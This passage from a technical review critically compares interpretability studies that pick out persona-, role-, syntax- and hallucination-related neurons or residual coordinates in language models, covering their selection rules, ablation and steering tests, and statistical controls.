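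Other studies have changed abstention without using a role prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering a model's confidence changed how often it abstained. It attributes 67% of the total effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the model's policy for when to abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar effect in Gemma 4 when steering along a direction for stated confidence. Huang and colleagues may therefore have used a role prompt to find a general mechanism for confidence or abstention. Their coordinates do respond to the role, so "role-sensitive" is an accurate label, but this doesn't mean that their function is to represent roles.

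### Transfer from instruction-tuned models to base models

To test whether instruction tuning creates this mechanism, Huang and colleagues added the vector from each instruction-tuned model to the matching base model. The table shows the base models' abstention rates under the non-expert prompt, in per cent.

| Base model | No edit | Its own vector | Vector from the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
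| Llama-3-8B | 61.17 | 42.59 | 7.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.86 | 84.35 | 23.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.25 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

Accuracy also rose with the transferred vector, from 20.67% to 47.47% in Llama, from 3.30% to 34.33% in Mistral and from 57.02% to 68.01% in Qwen3.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the mechanism already exists after pretraining and that instruction tuning sharpens it. The transfer shows that the later layers of a base model can use the signal, but it is harder to tell whether the tuned vector is sharper or just larger. The researchers used α = 4 for the transferred vectors, but if the two personas' activations lie further apart in an instruction-tuned model, the same multiplier steers the model more strongly. Scaling both vectors to the same length would separate the two explanations. In Qwen3, the base model's own vector already removes nearly all abstention, which leaves little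 room for a tuned vector to do better.

Each of the three transfers is between models of the same lineage, where coordinates keep roughly the same meaning. The study did not add a Llama vector to Mistral, and there would be little reason to expect that to work. But the procedure gives similar results in all three families: the personas' activations differ most in the middle layers (11–19 in Llama, 14–21 in Mistral and 17–25 in Qwen3), and a vector extracted from each model reduces that model's abstention.

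### Zeroing the coordinates of clinical roles

Liang and colleagues asked whether a model told to act as a medical student reasons differently from one told to act as a senior doctor. They used GPT-4o to write prompts for ten clinical roles, each describing the role's background and behaviour, though the published results cover only seven or nine roles at a time. They took questions from three collections: 1,273 from the US medical licensing exam (the MedQA test set), 4,183 from Indian entrance exams and 1,083 on medical subjects from MMLU.

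The roles made little difference to accuracy in any of six models: four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 7B to 72B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On the licensing questions, the 72B Qwen model scored 72.3% as a medical student and 70.7% as an expert doctor.

The neuron experiments cover only the 7B, 14B and 32B models. For each role, the researchers average the residual stream over all tokens in the prompt, do the same for a prompt without a role, and take the absolute difference for each coordinate. They pick the four layers with the largest average difference and, within each, the 5% of coordinates that differ most. In Qwen2.5-32B, whose residual stream has 5,120 coordinates, this is 256 per layer. They then set these coordinates to zero at every token and measure how much accuracy drops.

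The roles do not appear to have their own units, since zeroing a role's coordinates did not hurt that role more than any other. In the 32B model on MedQA, zeroing each role's own coordinates lowered the score by 5.1 percentage points for the resident, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. When the researchers swapped the coordinates of the student and the resident, they found no significant difference (p = 0.317 in the 14B model and 0.362 in the 32B).

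A non-significant result doesn't show that the effects are equal. Suppose that on 5% of the MedQA questions, the model would answer correctly after one of the two interventions (zeroing the student's coordinates or zeroing the resident's) but not after the other. The standard error of the difference in accuracy would then be about 0.6 points, and the test could easily miss a true difference of 1 point. A 1-point difference would be substantial because the whole effect is only about 5 points.

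The paper also reports inconsistent effect sizes without explaining the difference. A separate table on the effect of zeroing more coordinates lists accuracy drops between 0.427 and 0.757. For the setting used in the main experiments, the drop on MedQA is 0.460, roughly nine times the losses reported for individual roles in the 32B model. The model is not identified in the table. The comparison between roles may still be sound, but the overall size of the effect is uncertain.

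Another problem is that Liang and colleagues compare every role with a prompt that has no role, so a coordinate that responds to any long description of a doctor can enter every role's set. If the student's and the resident's sets are nearly the same, swapping one set for the other will make little difference, even if the model also has a few units specific to each role. Liang and colleagues don't report how much the sets overlap. Comparing the student with the resident directly, as Huang and colleagues did with the expert and the non-expert, would remove what the two roles share.

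### Averaging over prompts of different lengths

Averaging over all tokens can select coordinates unrelated to how a role affects the answer. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and the role description adds 50. A coordinate averages 0.2 on the original tokens, with or without the role, and 0.8 on the added ones. Its average over the longer prompt is (100 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8) / 150 = 0.4. The method would record a difference of 0.2, although the role hasn't changed how the model processes the question.

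The first token could make this worse. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes activations there hundreds or even thousands of times larger than those at other tokens. If a coordinate has a value of 1,500 at the first token and about zero everywhere else, its average is 15 over 100 tokens and 10 over 150. This difference of 5 comes from prompt length alone, and it would put the coordinate near the top of the ranking. It is not clear that this happened in the Qwen2.5 models, but the selection method does not prevent it.

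Either effect would tend to put the same coordinates into every role's set, which could help explain why zeroing one role's coordinates harmed the others about equally. Averaging only over the question's tokens would avoid the first effect, and would also avoid the second if the role description comes before the question. Huang and colleagues' method largely avoids both by using one token that is identical in the two prompts.

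### How far the two studies conflict

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert is expected to know the answer and a non-expert is not, whereas a resident and a senior physician are both competent and would normally attempt the question. Huang and colleagues tested a similar contrast on ARC, where Llama-3-8B abstained on 29.50% of questions as a "level 0 expert" but on only 3.98% at level 1 and 1.66% at level 3. Accuracy at levels 1 and 3 was 80.3% and 81.7%. Once the prompt implies competence, the degree hardly matters, which is close to what Liang and colleagues found for doctors.

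The medical questions also had no "I am not sure" option, so the study couldn't detect the main effect that Huang and colleagues describe. Both studies measured accuracy on questions that the model has to answer, and both found small effects.

Their interpretations conflict. Liang and colleagues conclude that role prompts affect linguistic style and leave the model's core decision-making the same, but Huang and colleagues found that at least one kind of role prompt strongly affects the model's decision whether to answer. The medical study supports a narrower conclusion, that its method found no units specific to one clinical role in three Qwen2.5 models. Researchers could test for the same effect in those models by giving them an option to abstain and comparing the doctors with someone who has no medical training.

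### Occupations, demographic groups and personality traits

Three other studies looked at MLP neurons instead of residual coordinates, and each used a different rule to select or score them.

Kang, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, compared personas such as a scientist and an artist on college science questions. They scored each neuron by how much the output of its feed-forward block would change without it. In Llama-3-8B, they compared the personas using the scores of all neurons rather than a selected set. The scores without a persona differed most from the rest, especially from the artist's. This may partly be because any persona adds words to the prompt.

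The behavioural differences were largest in GPT-3.5, a closed model whose neurons couldn't be examined. With an artist persona, it scored 28.2% in physics, down from 54.3% without a persona, and left 40.4% of the questions unanswered, citing a lack of knowledge. The persona had little effect on Llama-3-8B, the source of the neuron profiles. Its score fell only from 48.4% to 44.1%, and it declined to answer 2.6% of the questions.

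In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) asked five open models to judge texts as a person of a given age, race, gender or other group would. In each layer, they took the ten neurons with the highest activations during the model's response and removed those that were also in the top ten without the demographic prompt. They then tested whether attributes with a larger share of these "specialized" neurons brought the model closer to human judgements. The correlation was positive in some cases, such as toxicity judgements in Qwen2.5-7B (0.77), and negative in others, such as emotion judgements in Gemma 3 (−0.98). Each correlation is based on five to nine attributes, and the researchers didn't edit any neurons, so the study doesn't show that these neurons affect the judgements.

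In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) edited neurons. They told Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer questions from 30 topics as someone at one end or the other of a personality trait, for example extraverted or introverted. For each topic, they selected a neuron if the share of response tokens on which it was active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two ends. To make a model express a trait in a new situation, they strengthened the neurons selected for similar topics.

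A language model rated the trait in Llama-3-8B's responses, with a maximum combined score of 10 for the two ends of each trait. The new method averaged 9.59, compared with 9.43 for an earlier neuron-steering method that doesn't separate topics. This advantage came entirely from openness, where the new method scored 9.63 and the older one 8.50. The older method did better on agreeableness and conscientiousness. On a second benchmark, which the researchers built to cover all 30 topics, the new method scored higher on every trait, but by an average of only 0.17 points.

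Kamruzzaman et al. and Wei et al. both record a neuron's gate value before the up projection multiplies it, so a neuron can count as highly active even if it contributes almost nothing.

| Study | Unit | Comparison | Tokens | Rule | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Residual coordinate | Expert and non-expert | Last prompt token | Top 0.5% by average difference | Steering, zeroing |
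| Liang and colleagues | Residual coordinate | Clinical role and no role | All prompt tokens, averaged | Top 5% by difference, in four layers | Zeroing |
| Kang and colleagues | MLP neuron | Personas and no persona | Persona and question | Effect on block output, no cut-off | None |
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues | MLP neuron, gate value | Demographic prompt and none | Response | In the layer's top ten only with the prompt | None |
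| Wei and colleagues | MLP neuron, gate value | Opposite ends of a trait | Response | Active at least 10 points more often | Steering |

These rules can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's gate value is 5 on every token under one persona and 6 under another, and is always among the ten highest in its layer. A ranking by average difference could select this neuron. Wei and colleagues' rule would not, because the neuron is active on every token under both personas, and neither would Kamruzzaman and colleagues' rule, because the neuron never leaves the top ten. A neuron whose gate value barely rises above zero, but does so on 45% of tokens under one persona and 30% under the other, would pass Wei and colleagues' test but probably neither of the others.

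## Neurons selected by sentence role or by task

Unlike persona prompts, which name the role, sentences don't mark which phrase is the Agent, so researchers who study semantic roles have to add the labels themselves and look for neurons whose activity tracks them. Researchers who study tasks usually write two sets of inputs that differ in one respect, then select the units that respond most differently to the two sets. In both cases, researchers name the selected units after the labels or contrast they chose before looking inside the model.

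### Agent and Time neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small models on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. The question dataset has no role labels, so they used a separate model to add them. They counted a question as an Agent question if at least half of its answer overlapped with a phrase that the labelling model had labelled as an Agent.

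To select neurons, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. Each direction, or component, is a weighted sum of neurons, and a neuron's weight in the sum is its loading. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run PCA on the MLP activations for all the validation examples.
2. Keep the components on which the roles have different averages, according to an analysis of variance with p < 0.0001.
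3. Take the five neurons with the largest absolute loadings on each of these components, up to 20 neurons per layer for all roles together.

Suppose one component is 0.8 times neuron 1, minus 0.5 times neuron 2, plus small amounts of the others. If its average is 1.4 on Agent questions and 0.2 on the rest, it will probably pass the test, and neurons 1 and 2 will be at the top of the list. Neuron 2 has a negative loading, so it may be less active for Agents than for other roles. The analysis of variance shows only that some roles differ, not which ones. A neuron whose activations vary a lot also tends to have a large loading, even if the role accounts for little of that variation.

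The paper also measures the selectivity of individual neurons by dividing a neuron's mean activation for one role by its mean over all roles. The top Agent neuron in the second-smallest model has a ratio of 40.7, which does not necessarily indicate extreme specialisation. A neuron that was active only for Agents and zero otherwise could not have a ratio above the number of roles, which is far below 40. A higher ratio requires positive and negative activations that nearly cancel in the overall mean. This can easily happen because the non-linear function in these models returns small negative numbers for many inputs.

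### What the models lose without them

Griffiths and Musolesi zeroed one role's neurons, fine-tuned the model, and then measured its F1 score on questions about that role. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table shows the scores in per cent without and with the ablation. The scores without ablation are calculated from the published results and changes.

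| Model | Parameters in transformer layers | Agent F1 | Time F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.4 million | 2.9 → 0.0 | 4.9 → 2.4 |
| Small | 3.2 million | 13.5 → 11.5 | 14.6 → 9.8 |
| Base | 18.9 million | 12.5 → 14.4 | 24.4 → 22.0 |
| Medium | 56.7 million | 9.6 → 24.0 | 12.2 → 7.3 |

Removing Agent neurons hurts the two smaller models but helps the two larger ones, and removing Time neurons hurts all four. Removing Location or Manner neurons never lowers the score for that role. The researchers conclude that Time neurons are necessary at every size, but Agent neurons go from useful to harmful as models grow.

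These results are too weak to support that conclusion. The test set has about 500 questions, of which 104 concern Agents and 41 concern Time, so the changes in the Time column amount to one or two questions per model. Each result also comes from a single fine-tuning run. The only large change is in Medium's Agent score, which rose from 10 correct answers to 25. But removing Manner neurons from the same model raised its overall score by 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 for removing Agent neurons, so the gain may have little to do with Agents.

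The fine-tuned models' overall scores in the ablation tests are also strangely low, starting between 2.2% and 7.6%, compared with 44.6% to 65.8% on the full validation set. The paper attributes this to the small role-specific subsets, which would make the scores noisier but would not normally lower them this much. Starting scores this low make it hard to tell which neurons a skill depends on, because the models barely show the skill.

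The replications on two existing model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, are more convincing. The researchers froze the pretrained layers, trained the model's question-answering output, and then zeroed the neurons without further training. They ran each test with five random seeds. The table gives the change in F1 in percentage points.

| Model | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
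| GPT-2 Small (124M) | −9.4 ± 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | −0.8 ± 0.7 | −3.9 ± 1.6 |
| Pythia-70M | −8.3 ± 1.3 | not reported |
| Pythia-160M | −1.5 ± 1.1 | not reported |
| Pythia-410M | +0.5 ± 1.5 | −1.2 ± 0.9 |

Removing random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.4 points on average, so the large Agent effects in the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models are real. These effects also shrink as models grow in both families. The results don't support the claim that Agent neurons become harmful, since removing them raises the largest Pythia model's score by only half a point, well within the noise. Time neurons don't matter in every model, because removing them hardly affects GPT-2 Small's scores.

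Part of the decline may come from the selection rule. A limit of 20 neurons covers about 4% of a layer in the Tiny model, which has 512 MLP neurons per layer, but less than 1% of a layer in Medium, which has 3,072. A larger model could depend on its Agent neurons just as much but have more of them than the method can select. The models also contain information about roles outside these few neurons. Training only the word embeddings and the output, with Medium's pretrained layers frozen, gave an F1 of 44.7%, compared with 26.1% for the same procedure on an untrained network.

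### COMPASS and the circuits for semantic roles

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for semantic roles at a coarser level. Their method, COMPASS, finds attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) and whole MLP layers, which each contain thousands of neurons. It can show roughly where in the network a role matters, but it can't identify a single Agent neuron.

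COMPASS uses pairs of unfinished sentences that differ only in the words that mark the role. After "The courier delivered the package to the", the expected word is a destination such as "office". After "The courier delivered the package with the", it is an instrument such as "truck". The researchers kept only the pairs for which the model predicted the right word in both sentences. They then used a form of attribution patching, which estimates from gradients how much each connection between components contributes to the prediction. They called the 200 strongest connections the circuit for that role.

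In Pythia-1B, 20 components account for 89% to 94% of the total attribution in each of the four main circuits. This is less concentrated than it sounds, because each total covers only the components in that circuit, of which there are fewer than 40. The circuits also share components. One attention head in layer 12 appears in the final circuits of seven of the eight roles examined, so it is not specific to any of them.

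The researchers ran the model with only the circuit's connections active, and they also checked whether removing the circuit lowered performance at two or more successive stages of training. By the removal test, the Instrument circuit becomes necessary after 32 of the 143,000 training steps and the Location circuit after 128. The Beneficiary circuit, for the person an action benefits, never passes. The Time circuit passes at step 0, before any training, which suggests that the test is unreliable early in training, because an untrained model can't predict the right word.

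It is also unclear whether these circuits represent roles or prepositions. "To the" and "with the" are strong hints about the next word, whatever comes before them. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that the Time circuit works by matching fixed expressions. The simplified diagram of that circuit has no attention heads, and without attention a model can respond only to the last token of the prompt. A stricter test would keep the preposition and change the role, as in the paper's examples "with the truck" (a tool) and "with Mary" (a companion).

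Aljaafari and colleagues measured how much carries over between models by calculating the Jaccard overlap of the 30 strongest components for each role. Between Pythia-1B and a Llama model of the same size, the overlap was 0.59 for components (about 22 of 30 shared) and 0.17 for connections (about 9 of 30). The highest component overlap between any two Pythia models was 0.44. The researchers conclude that the models use similar components but connect them differently.

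The comparison has no chance baseline, and the overlap expected by chance could be high. Pythia-1B has only 16 MLP layers, and its circuits rely heavily on them. If the two lists of 30 shared only those 16 layers, the overlap would be 16/44, or 0.36. Attention heads, like neurons, have no common numbering across separately trained models, so a match between two heads with the same number means little. The paper's tables also probably contain a copying error, because the concentration figures for Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M are identical to three decimal places for three of the four roles.

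### The localizer

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. They call this comparison a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to language models in *The LLM Language Network*.

They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, taken from the brain studies. After every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the last token, so their "units" are residual coordinates. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 of them. For each coordinate they calculated Welch's t statistic,

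t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the coordinate's mean activation sizes on sentences and on non-words, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. As with the t-test that Huang and colleagues tried, a small but consistent difference can rank high. The 1% of coordinates with the highest t are the model's language units.

Zeroing the language units severely impairs a model's output. In one demonstration, all five intact models continued "The quick brown fox" in the usual way. Without its language units, Mistral-7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it continued normally when the researchers zeroed the same number of random coordinates instead. Across ten models, zeroing only 0.125% of the coordinates caused a large drop on three language benchmarks, while zeroing random ones had little effect.

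### A small selection by t statistic

The invented example below has four residual coordinates and four inputs of each kind. The localizer ignores the sign of an activation, so the means are of absolute values.

| Coordinate | Activations on sentences | Activations on non-words | Means | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 8, 2 | 4, 0, 3, 1 | 5.0 and 2.0 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.1 and 0.7 | 6.9 |
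| C | 20, 21, 19, 20 | 20, 19, 21, 20 | 20.0 and 20.0 | 0 |
| D | −2.0, −2.2, −1.8, −2.0 | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0 |

For A, the variances are 16.7 and 3.3, so the denominator is √(16.7/4 + 3.3/4), or about 2.24, and t is 3.0/2.24. For B, both variances are about 0.0067, the denominator is 0.058, and t is 0.4/0.058.

If the method keeps the top quarter, it selects B. Ranking by raw difference, as Huang and colleagues did for personas, would select A, whose difference is more than seven times B's. Ranking by average activity, as ARM's score for tool calls does, would select C, which responds equally to everything.

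The localizer misses coordinate D. D's sign perfectly separates sentences from non-words, but its absolute values are the same for both, so its t is zero. This matters for the residual stream, where later layers can respond differently to −2 and 2. The method also discards coordinates that are more active on non-words, because their t is negative.

Choosing a top percentage of neurons always selects some, even when the two sets of inputs do not differ in any meaningful way. The selection therefore needs a check on whether new examples would select the same neurons.

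### Units that respond to syntax

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) included such a check in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. BLiMP covers 67 syntactic phenomena, with 1,000 pairs each. For each phenomenon, the researchers compared the grammatical sentences with the ungrammatical ones and selected the top 1% of residual coordinates by t statistic, which is 870 coordinates in Gemma-3-4B.

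The researchers split each phenomenon's pairs in half and ran the selection on each half separately. Averaged over the models, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their coordinates, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected for two random selections. When they used only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was 1.03%. This control rules out the explanation that the method repeatedly selects the same few coordinates because their activations are unusually large or variable.

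For the ablation tests, they used half of the pairs to select coordinates and the other half to measure accuracy. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Coordinates removed | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
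| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Zeroing a small set of the selected coordinates clearly damages the model more than zeroing random ones. At 5%, most of the difference disappears, because zeroing that much of the residual stream damages the model regardless of which coordinates are chosen.

The effect also varied widely around the average. At 1%, accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B, but by only 3.9 on average in the other five models. In DeepSeek's 7B model it fell by 0.8. Across the 67 phenomena, the overlap of the two halves, which measures how reliable the selection was, correlated only weakly with the drop in accuracy (0.16, not statistically significant). A coordinate can respond to ungrammatical sentences every time without being necessary for identifying the better sentence.

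The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the researchers describe a single average over all coordinates in all layers, rather than one per coordinate. This average is almost zero in five of the models, so replacing coordinates with it is nearly the same as setting them to zero. The rise in the random result from 1.68 to 5.82 must therefore come mainly from GPT2-XL or Gemma, where the results of the two methods differ more. Using a separate average for each coordinate would show whether the effect depends on the unnatural value of zero.

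### What the syntax units have in common

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the coordinates selected for different phenomena. The clearest group is the agreement phenomena, in which one word's form depends on another's. Determiners agree with nouns ("these cats"), verbs with subjects ("the cats sleep") and anaphors with the words they refer back to ("the girl saw herself"). The table shows the average percentage of selected coordinates that two phenomena share.

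| Type of agreement | With the same type | With other types of agreement | With other syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Subject and verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

Most other categories in the benchmark, which linguists defined on theoretical grounds, show a much weaker pattern. Phenomena involving quantifiers share 2.1% of their coordinates with each other and 3.0% with phenomena from other categories. No coordinate in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, although one in Gemma was selected for 52. The models don't seem to have a general set of syntax units.

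Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the agreement units respond to any odd word. They took grammatical sentences, replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, and ran the selection on the difference between the two versions. The selected coordinates overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. They note that this is lower than the overlap between different types of agreement and conclude that the units mainly track syntax. But it is higher than the 5.7% to 8.2% overlap between agreement and other syntax. Some of what the agreement phenomena share may therefore be a response to a changed or unexpected word rather than to a broken rule.

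A finer search covered the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks before the model adds them to the residual stream. Agreement relied mostly on MLP outputs, while phenomena that link distant parts of a sentence relied more on attention. The units are still entries in a block's output, to which all of the layer's MLP neurons or attention heads contribute, so the study did not identify individual MLP neurons for agreement.

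The researchers used Gemma to extend the comparison to other languages. Agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10.0% on average, and those for Chinese and English by 2.2%, barely above chance. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement (rank correlation 0.46). These comparisons are all within Gemma, so they show that it reuses units across languages, but not that different models have the same units.

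### How the contrast names the units

The studies by AlKhamissi and Kryvosheieva use nearly the same calculation on the same kind of unit but compare different inputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare sentences with non-words to find "language units", while Kryvosheieva's study compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones to find "syntax-responsive units". AlKhamissi and colleagues also found two other kinds of unit by changing the inputs and averaging over all tokens. They compared hard and easy arithmetic problems to find "multiple demand" units, named after a brain network that is active during difficult tasks. They compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find "theory of mind" units, named after the ability to reason about what other people think.

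The evidence for these names was weaker than for "language". Removing the multiple demand units hurt maths performance as expected, with larger drops on harder problems, in only three of ten models. Removing the theory of mind units had the expected effect on questions about beliefs in four of ten. The story contrast uses ten stories of each kind. With so few, about 1% of coordinates would have a t above 2.5 by chance even if none responded to beliefs. Since the method keeps exactly 1%, much of the selected set could easily be noise.

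The ablation shows that a model needs its language units to process text, but despite their name, those units could also serve every other ability. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input and so fails at any task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

Researchers can select units using labels as well as contrasts. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selected units in Llama-3 by part of speech. Removing the "adjective" units changed the part of speech that the model assigned in 59.2% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random units. For "noun" units, the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. These differences show that the selected units are relevant to the task. A test of specificity would be needed to show that the adjective units matter less for nouns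 or verbs.

Suppose coordinate B from the worked example simply becomes more active when the next word is easy to predict. It would respond more to sentences than to non-words, and probably more to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. It could also be more active after "with the" than after "to the", if instruments were easier to guess than destinations. Depending on the experiment, researchers could call it a language unit, a syntax unit or part of an Instrument circuit. Each experiment would measure a real difference, but none of these names would describe what the coordinate does. The 46-task study by Han and colleagues reduces this problem by using closely matched pairs of inputs and by comparing the neurons for each task with those for all the other tasks.

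## When a selected neuron can be said to carry a role

A selected neuron is named after the contrast used to select it, so the claim that it carries a role R needs separate testing. That claim combines five conditions, and each needs its own control.

| Condition | What it requires | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Response | The neurons' activity tracks R | The same measurement on random neurons |
| Removal | Ablating the neurons weakens R | Random neurons from the same layers with similar activity |
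| Activation | Strengthening the neurons produces R | A random change of the same size |
| Specificity | Other roles and abilities survive the ablation | Neurons selected for another role |
| Generality | The results hold for new wordings and subjects | Prompts and subjects kept out of the selection |

### Meeting one condition and failing another

Neurons can respond reliably to something without controlling it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) describes neurons whose activity helps detect hallucinations (fluent but false statements) in medical answers. Intervening on these neurons shifted the model's output by about 0.012 on the paper's scale, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and stronger interventions did not reliably change whether answers were correct.

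Removing the neurons selected for a role can impair performance even if those neurons are not specific to that role. When Liang and colleagues zeroed the coordinates selected for a medical student role, accuracy fell, but zeroing those selected for another clinical role lowered it about as much. A comparison with random units, such as Griffiths and Musolesi's test of Agent neurons in GPT-2 Small, would not have revealed this lack of specificity.

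Activating neurons can also produce the expected result when removing them does not. Huang and colleagues' steering made the non-expert persona answer more questions, but so did zeroing the same coordinates, which should have had the opposite effect. Removal can have no effect because other neurons do the same job, so a null result doesn't prove that the selected neurons do nothing.

In tests that remove or activate neurons, the random neurons need to match the selected ones in number, in layer, and in how much they change the residual stream. Zeroing an MLP neuron changes the residual stream by a vector of length |a| × ‖w_out‖, where a is the neuron's activation and ‖w_out‖ is the length of its output weight vector. If a selected neuron has an activation of 4 and output weights of length 0.5, zeroing it produces a change of length 2. For a random neuron with the same output length and an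 activation of 0.2, the change is only 0.1. Comparing ten neurons like the first with ten like the second would mostly compare large changes with small ones. The layer matters because a change in an early layer passes through more of the network.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses a fairly careful design. The researchers suppressed neurons linked to invented citations, amplified them in a separate test, and suppressed the same number of random neurons in five trials. The output remained valid JSON in 97% to 100% of cases, so broken formatting could not explain a change in the hallucination rate. The control would have been stronger if the random neurons had also matched the selected ones in activity.

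### The original hallucination neurons

Hallucination is a behaviour rather than a role, but the claim that particular neurons produce it has the same structure as the claim that particular neurons carry a role. Several groups have retested the hallucination claim. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons can predict when the model will hallucinate.

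The researchers asked each model questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. They then scored every MLP neuron at each token:

score = length of (a × w_out) / length of the MLP block's whole output

For example, a neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 6 scores 0.05. The researchers averaged the scores over the words that state the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is". They trained a logistic regression, a classifier that gives each neuron a weight, to separate false answers from true answers and filler. An L1 penalty on the total size of the weights pushed most of them to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the hallucination neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left about nine neurons in the model.

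Across six models, classifiers built on the selected neurons correctly labelled 70.1% to 83.6% of TriviaQA answers, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also did better than the random-neuron classifiers on biomedical questions and on a second general-knowledge set. The results were less consistent for questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. Five models scored between 71.9% and 96.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, which is worse than guessing.

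This is good evidence for the response condition, but the evidence on activation is weaker. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured what they call over-compliance, such as accepting a false premise or abandoning a correct answer when challenged. Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. They describe no equivalent test with random neurons, so some of the rise could come from disturbing the model. The neurons were also selected using false answers to trivia questions, so even with a perfect control, the experiment would show that they affect compliance, not that they cause those false answers.

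The model's performance on TriviaQA after suppression is not independent evidence of specificity, because the researchers chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly to preserve that performance.

### Whether they generalise

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether hallucination neurons generalize across six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and software vulnerabilities. They used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each domain, training a separate classifier on each domain and testing it on all six. The average ROC-AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, where 0.5 is chance. The gap appeared in every model, ranging from 0.160 to 0.294.

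In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (September 2026) found more favourable results for factual questions. They repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same lineage. They used TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The table compares some transfers from the two studies. The figures from Vaddi and Vaddi are averages over five models, while those from Cavus and colleagues are for Gemma alone.

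| Study | Trained on | Tested on | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.811 |
| Cavus and colleagues | TriviaQA | BioASQ | 0.868 |
| Cavus and colleagues | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.721 |
| Cavus and colleagues | BioASQ | TriviaQA | 0.626 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.861 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | TriviaQA | Law | 0.582 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | TriviaQA | Software vulnerabilities | 0.510 |
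| Vaddi and Vaddi | Law | Science | 0.698 |

The most likely explanation is that the classifiers transfer between sets of factual questions but not between very different tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a wrong judgement about whether a financial statement is positive or a piece of code is vulnerable. Such errors needn't involve inventing a fact. Their results therefore show that the neurons don't signal error in general, but Gao and colleagues tested a narrower claim.

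Some transfers fell far below chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that neurons which predict mistakes in one domain predict correct answers in another. A simpler explanation is possible for tasks with two options. If a model's mistakes on one task mostly occur when it answers "yes", a classifier could learn to detect "yes" instead of mistakes. It would then score below 0.5 on a task where most mistakes are "no". Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each option would rule this out. Some test sets are also small, with as few as 26 examples.

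### Whether they cause hallucinations

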